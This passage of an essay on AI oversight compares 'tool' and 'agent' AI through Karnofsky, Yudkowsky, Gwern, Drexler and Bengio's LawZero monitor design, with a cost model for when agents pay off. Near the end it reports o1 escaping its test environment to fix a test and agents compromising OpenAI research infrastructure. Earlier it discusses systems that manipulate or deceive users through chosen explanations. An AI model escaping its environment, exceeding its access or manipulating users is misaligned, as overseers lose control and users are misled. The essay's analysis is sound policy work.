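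- People can understand the advice well enough to reject it when it is bad.

The history of AI supports the premise about separation. One program wrote Shakey's plans and another supervised them, and navy officers decided what to do with FRESH's recommendations. A modern language model writes a request, and an ordinary program carries it out. But this separation also makes a tool easy to convert into an agent. Karnofsky himself described how a tool that needed more data could ask permission at first, and how its programmers could remove steps of human review once it had proved reliable. A company could do the same with purchases or changes to code.

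Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered later that year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He pointed out that most software acts without waiting for approval. A computer reallocates memory and a car changes its fuel mix automatically, but people notice the programs that require their input and overlook the rest. Yudkowsky added that AI researchers mostly rely on human help where the machine cannot yet do the job. This was true of several earlier projects. In Navlab 5, researchers worked the pedals while the minivan steered, and SRI's repair consultant left the manual work to an apprentice.

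Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice of a system much smarter than themselves. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue to justify a pawn move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of continuations. If a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people could not work out for themselves whether the protein would fold as promised.

The protein example is weaker than it looks because a laboratory can make the protein and examine it. In the competition that DeepMind's AlphaFold won, the judges compared its predictions with shapes that scientists had measured. Checking an answer can be much easier than understanding it, but officers approving targets with Maven may not have time to check.

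His other objection was that a system might choose explanations by their effect on the user. If it chose them to make the user happy, it might persuade the user to take drugs. If it chose them to produce good outcomes, it might say something false to get the user to do the right thing. FRESH and XCON could not do this, since nobody had programmed them to seek a particular reaction. The danger is greater for chatbots, because companies train them partly on people's approval of their answers.

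Some people had told Karnofsky that programmers would build agents anyway, to gain power before a rival team did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so it would be better to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Security against reckless programmers would not have prevented the agents of the 2020s, which arrived more gradually as companies sold them to customers who wanted help with programming and could start with small jobs.

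### Gwern on speed and learning

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools on both economic value and intelligence.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process speeds up when one part of it becomes faster. If a person's approval takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. If approval takes half the time, the limit is double the original speed. A trading firm that competes over microseconds cannot accept this limit, so it keeps people out of most decisions. People may then be too slow to stop a mistake. In 2012, faulty software at one such firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $400 million in under an hour.

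Gwern uses "advanced chess", in which people play with help from computers, to show how a person's contribution can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

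But an agent's speed matters only when human approval would take up a large share of the time. An officer who spent ten minutes checking FRESH's choice of cruiser would hardly have delayed a voyage of several days. Apple also chose less autonomy when it made Siri much simpler than CALO, the office assistant Siri descended from.

Gwern expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". That exception covers most of the agents built before the 2020s, including the Autonomous Land Vehicle, so their failure is not evidence against this prediction. The years since 2023 are a better test, because agents have become good enough to compete and many businesses now pay for them. Gwern also accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption in some fields.

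The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more if it can choose what to look at and what to try. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the results are clear may need only a fraction of the patients in a fixed-size trial. A neural network does better if it can concentrate on the most relevant part of a text or picture. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent with enough experience to know when acting helps should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always restrict itself to giving advice.

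Anthropic's debugging agent showed this advantage when it found the cause of a crash by changing one setting at a time. OpenAI's Universe project is a reason for caution, because its agents made little progress by trial and error until they had human examples to copy. Gwern largely agrees, calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Companies later got better results by training models first to predict text and then to act.

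The argument about intelligence is also compatible with leaving some decisions to people. A program can choose what to read, run experiments on an isolated computer and then give its findings to a person. Gwern has good reasons for letting AI do all of that, but they don't show that it also needs the power to spend money or fire a weapon.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubted that anyone needed a single, all-purpose agent with open-ended goals. Customers want particular services, such as translation or spacecraft design, none of which requires every possible ability. Many separate programs could also speed up AI research without any one program rewriting itself. Together they could provide what people hoped to get from a general agent, while letting people test each program separately.

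Drexler's services could include agents with limited tasks, and he expected competition to give machines control of missile guidance and financial trading. He thought people would keep the strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and allow more time. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options," he wrote. Even a fast response can follow a plan that people approved long before. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop but allows for an immediate counterstrike.

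Experience in the 1980s supported his preference for specialised programs. Expert systems built for one job worked, while DARPA's general-purpose expert-system shells disappointed. In the 2020s, however, companies had more success with general models, and customers now use Claude for both programming and legal work.

Drexler's division between strategy and tactics has held up better. Claude Code's users still make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to Claude. This doesn't show that people will keep the planning for themselves, since they may be doing it only because the models still plan badly. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI hopes to build would be a stronger test.

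He was probably too relaxed about AI research itself. He thought basic research could be fast and safe with relatively little human guidance, because it was separate from products that act in the world. Agents have since compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Drexler and Gwern both expected agents to take over fast, limited tasks, so they disagreed less than the titles of their works suggest. Drexler also thought people would probably build general agents unless someone prevented it, because so many wanted to, though he saw little practical need for them.

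### When an agent pays

An invented example can make the incentive clearer. Suppose a finished task is worth $100 to a customer. With a tool, the customer spends $30 of human time and always succeeds, for a gain of $70. An agent needs only $5 of monitoring. It succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs the customer an amount *L* on top of the lost $100. The agent's average gain is therefore:

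100*p* − 5 − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is more than $70 when:

*p* > 1 − 25/(100 + *L*)

The agent is worth using only if its failure rate is below 25/(100 + *L*), where 25 is the saving in human time and 100 + *L* is the difference between a success and a failure.

| Extra cost of a failure | Success rate the agent needs | Failures the customer can afford |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | about 79% | 1 in 5 |
| $200 | about 92% | 1 in 12 |
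| $10,000 | about 99.8% | 1 in 400 |

An agent that succeeds 85 per cent of the time gains $77 on average in the first row, so it is worth using there, but only $50 in the second, where the tool is better. This helps explain why agents spread early in programming, where tests catch many mistakes and people can usually undo the rest.

Long tasks need much greater reliability at each step. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent must get each step right about 99.2 per cent of the time to have a 92 per cent chance of success.

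The example leaves out speed and scale. If the agent in the second row could finish two tasks while a person with a tool finished one, it would gain $100, compared with $70 for the tool. The example also treats failures as independent, although thousands of copies of the same agent could make the same mistake at once. People using tools also get tired and make errors.

The most important omission is harm to other people. Suppose a failure costs $200, of which the customer pays $20 and strangers bear $180. A customer whose agent succeeds 85 per cent of the time gains $7 a task by switching from the tool, while the strangers lose an average of $27. The customer therefore has an incentive to use the agent, even though switching leaves the customer and strangers together $20 a task worse off.

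### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, is trying to build an advanced AI that is not an agent. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. It works roughly like this:

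1. In training, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true". It can then learn why people write what they do without adopting their aims.
2. It looks for hypotheses that explain the evidence, and uses them to estimate probabilities.
3. The training rewards it for good explanations and never for what happens in the world after it answers.
4. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles actions such as searches. A guardrail withholds any answer that seems too risky.

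The third step is the most important for safety. If training rewarded a system whenever events matched its forecasts, the system might learn to predict a bank run in a way that caused one. LawZero calls the absence of such an incentive "consequence invariance". It thinks ordinary training, which combines imitating people with rewards for approval, can teach a model to flatter or deceive. This is close to the danger Yudkowsky described in 2012.

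Yudkowsky had also complained that tools sounded safe only when described in plain English, and asked for the mathematics. Bengio's team supplied some of it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They argue that serious harm would require the predictor to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. The training gives it no incentive to do this and penalises the false probabilities this would require. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is extremely small.

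The team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions. The proof covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, not misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems that people build around the predictor.

LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action is harmful, and block the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This could make agents safer but also more popular. In the invented example, a guardrail that reduced the cost of a failure from $200 to $20 would lower the success rate an agent needs from 92 to 79 per cent.

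### LawZero's budget

LawZero started with 15 staff and nearly $30 million. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists LawZero's donors as Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that it had raised more than $35 million by August 2025, including a grant from the Gates Foundation. NVIDIA, whose chips most AI companies use, donated computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026).

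In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments promised LawZero much more, "up to" C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), so the final amount could be smaller. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing in Canada. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure. If the two governments pay in full, they will supply most of its known funding, which may make it harder for LawZero to stay independent of them.

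Even the full amount is small by commercial standards. Bengio expected the first $30 million to last about 18 months, or $20 million a year. Anthropic spent about $20 million a day on computing in 2025. C$300 million, a little over US$200 million, would have paid for about two days of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old.

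These comparisons exaggerate the difference in research effort, because much of Anthropic's computing serves customers. But LawZero also needs to train and test its system at scale. If Scientist AI turns out less capable than commercial models, it will be hard to tell whether the design or the budget was responsible.

### Limits and taxes

Other proposals would change the rules instead of funding a different system. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as people give up control. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported about 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people caught the error by checking other warning systems.

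At the top of the scale, a system writes and runs its own code. Coding agents now do this routinely, though often on isolated computers and with a person checking occasionally. Read literally, the proposal would ban some of the most successful AI products. A ban on running new code without supervision would be easier to defend, but regulators would have to decide how much supervision was enough.

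The economist Erik Brynjolfsson wants to change what companies gain from replacing people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argued that researchers, businesses and governments put too much effort into automating work and too little into augmenting workers, or helping them do things they could not do before. He partly blames taxes. If two companies each make a billion dollars in profit with AI, one with a thousand employees and the other with none, the first also pays payroll taxes, and its workers pay tax on their wages.

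Lower taxes on labour would make tools more attractive, but perhaps not by much. If $5 of the $30 for human time in the invented example were tax, removing it would raise the success rate an agent needs from 79 to 83 per cent when failures are cheap, and from 92 to 93 per cent when they are expensive. Governments would also struggle to decide which products to reward for augmenting workers. A coding agent lets the expert who directs it do more than she could alone, but it can also replace another worker.

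### Replies to the case for tools

The simplest objection to funding tools is that anyone can turn a capable tool into an agent by running it in a loop. A programmer can ask a predictor which action would probably achieve a goal, carry out the answer and ask again. LawZero controls the code around its own system, but someone else might run a copy without a guardrail. LawZero also says its current research includes "agentic extensions", which suggests that even an organisation founded to avoid agents sees a need for them.

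*Tools want to become agents* takes the objection further, arguing that a powerful tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, because it is the most capable resource its owner has. The owner can refuse, but only by giving up the best available plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training models for harder tasks also makes them more likely to act. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

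Tools can also do harm without becoming agents. Gwern mentions complaints that navigation apps make traffic worse, because thousands of drivers follow advice that suits each of them separately. Drexler warned that limited services could help criminals or become addictive. When a tool gives advice too fast to check, as Maven can, a person's approval may add little protection.

Keeping people in charge also has a downside when agents would do the job better. A scout vehicle that drives itself can keep soldiers out of danger, and Anthropic's research agents did useful experiments cheaply. In advanced chess, people eventually made their teams worse. Requiring approval for every action would lose many of these benefits, even in jobs where all the harm from a failure would fall on the customer, who can decide whether the risk is worthwhile. The case for a legal limit is strongest where a failure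 would harm other people, because the customer then has too little reason to be careful.
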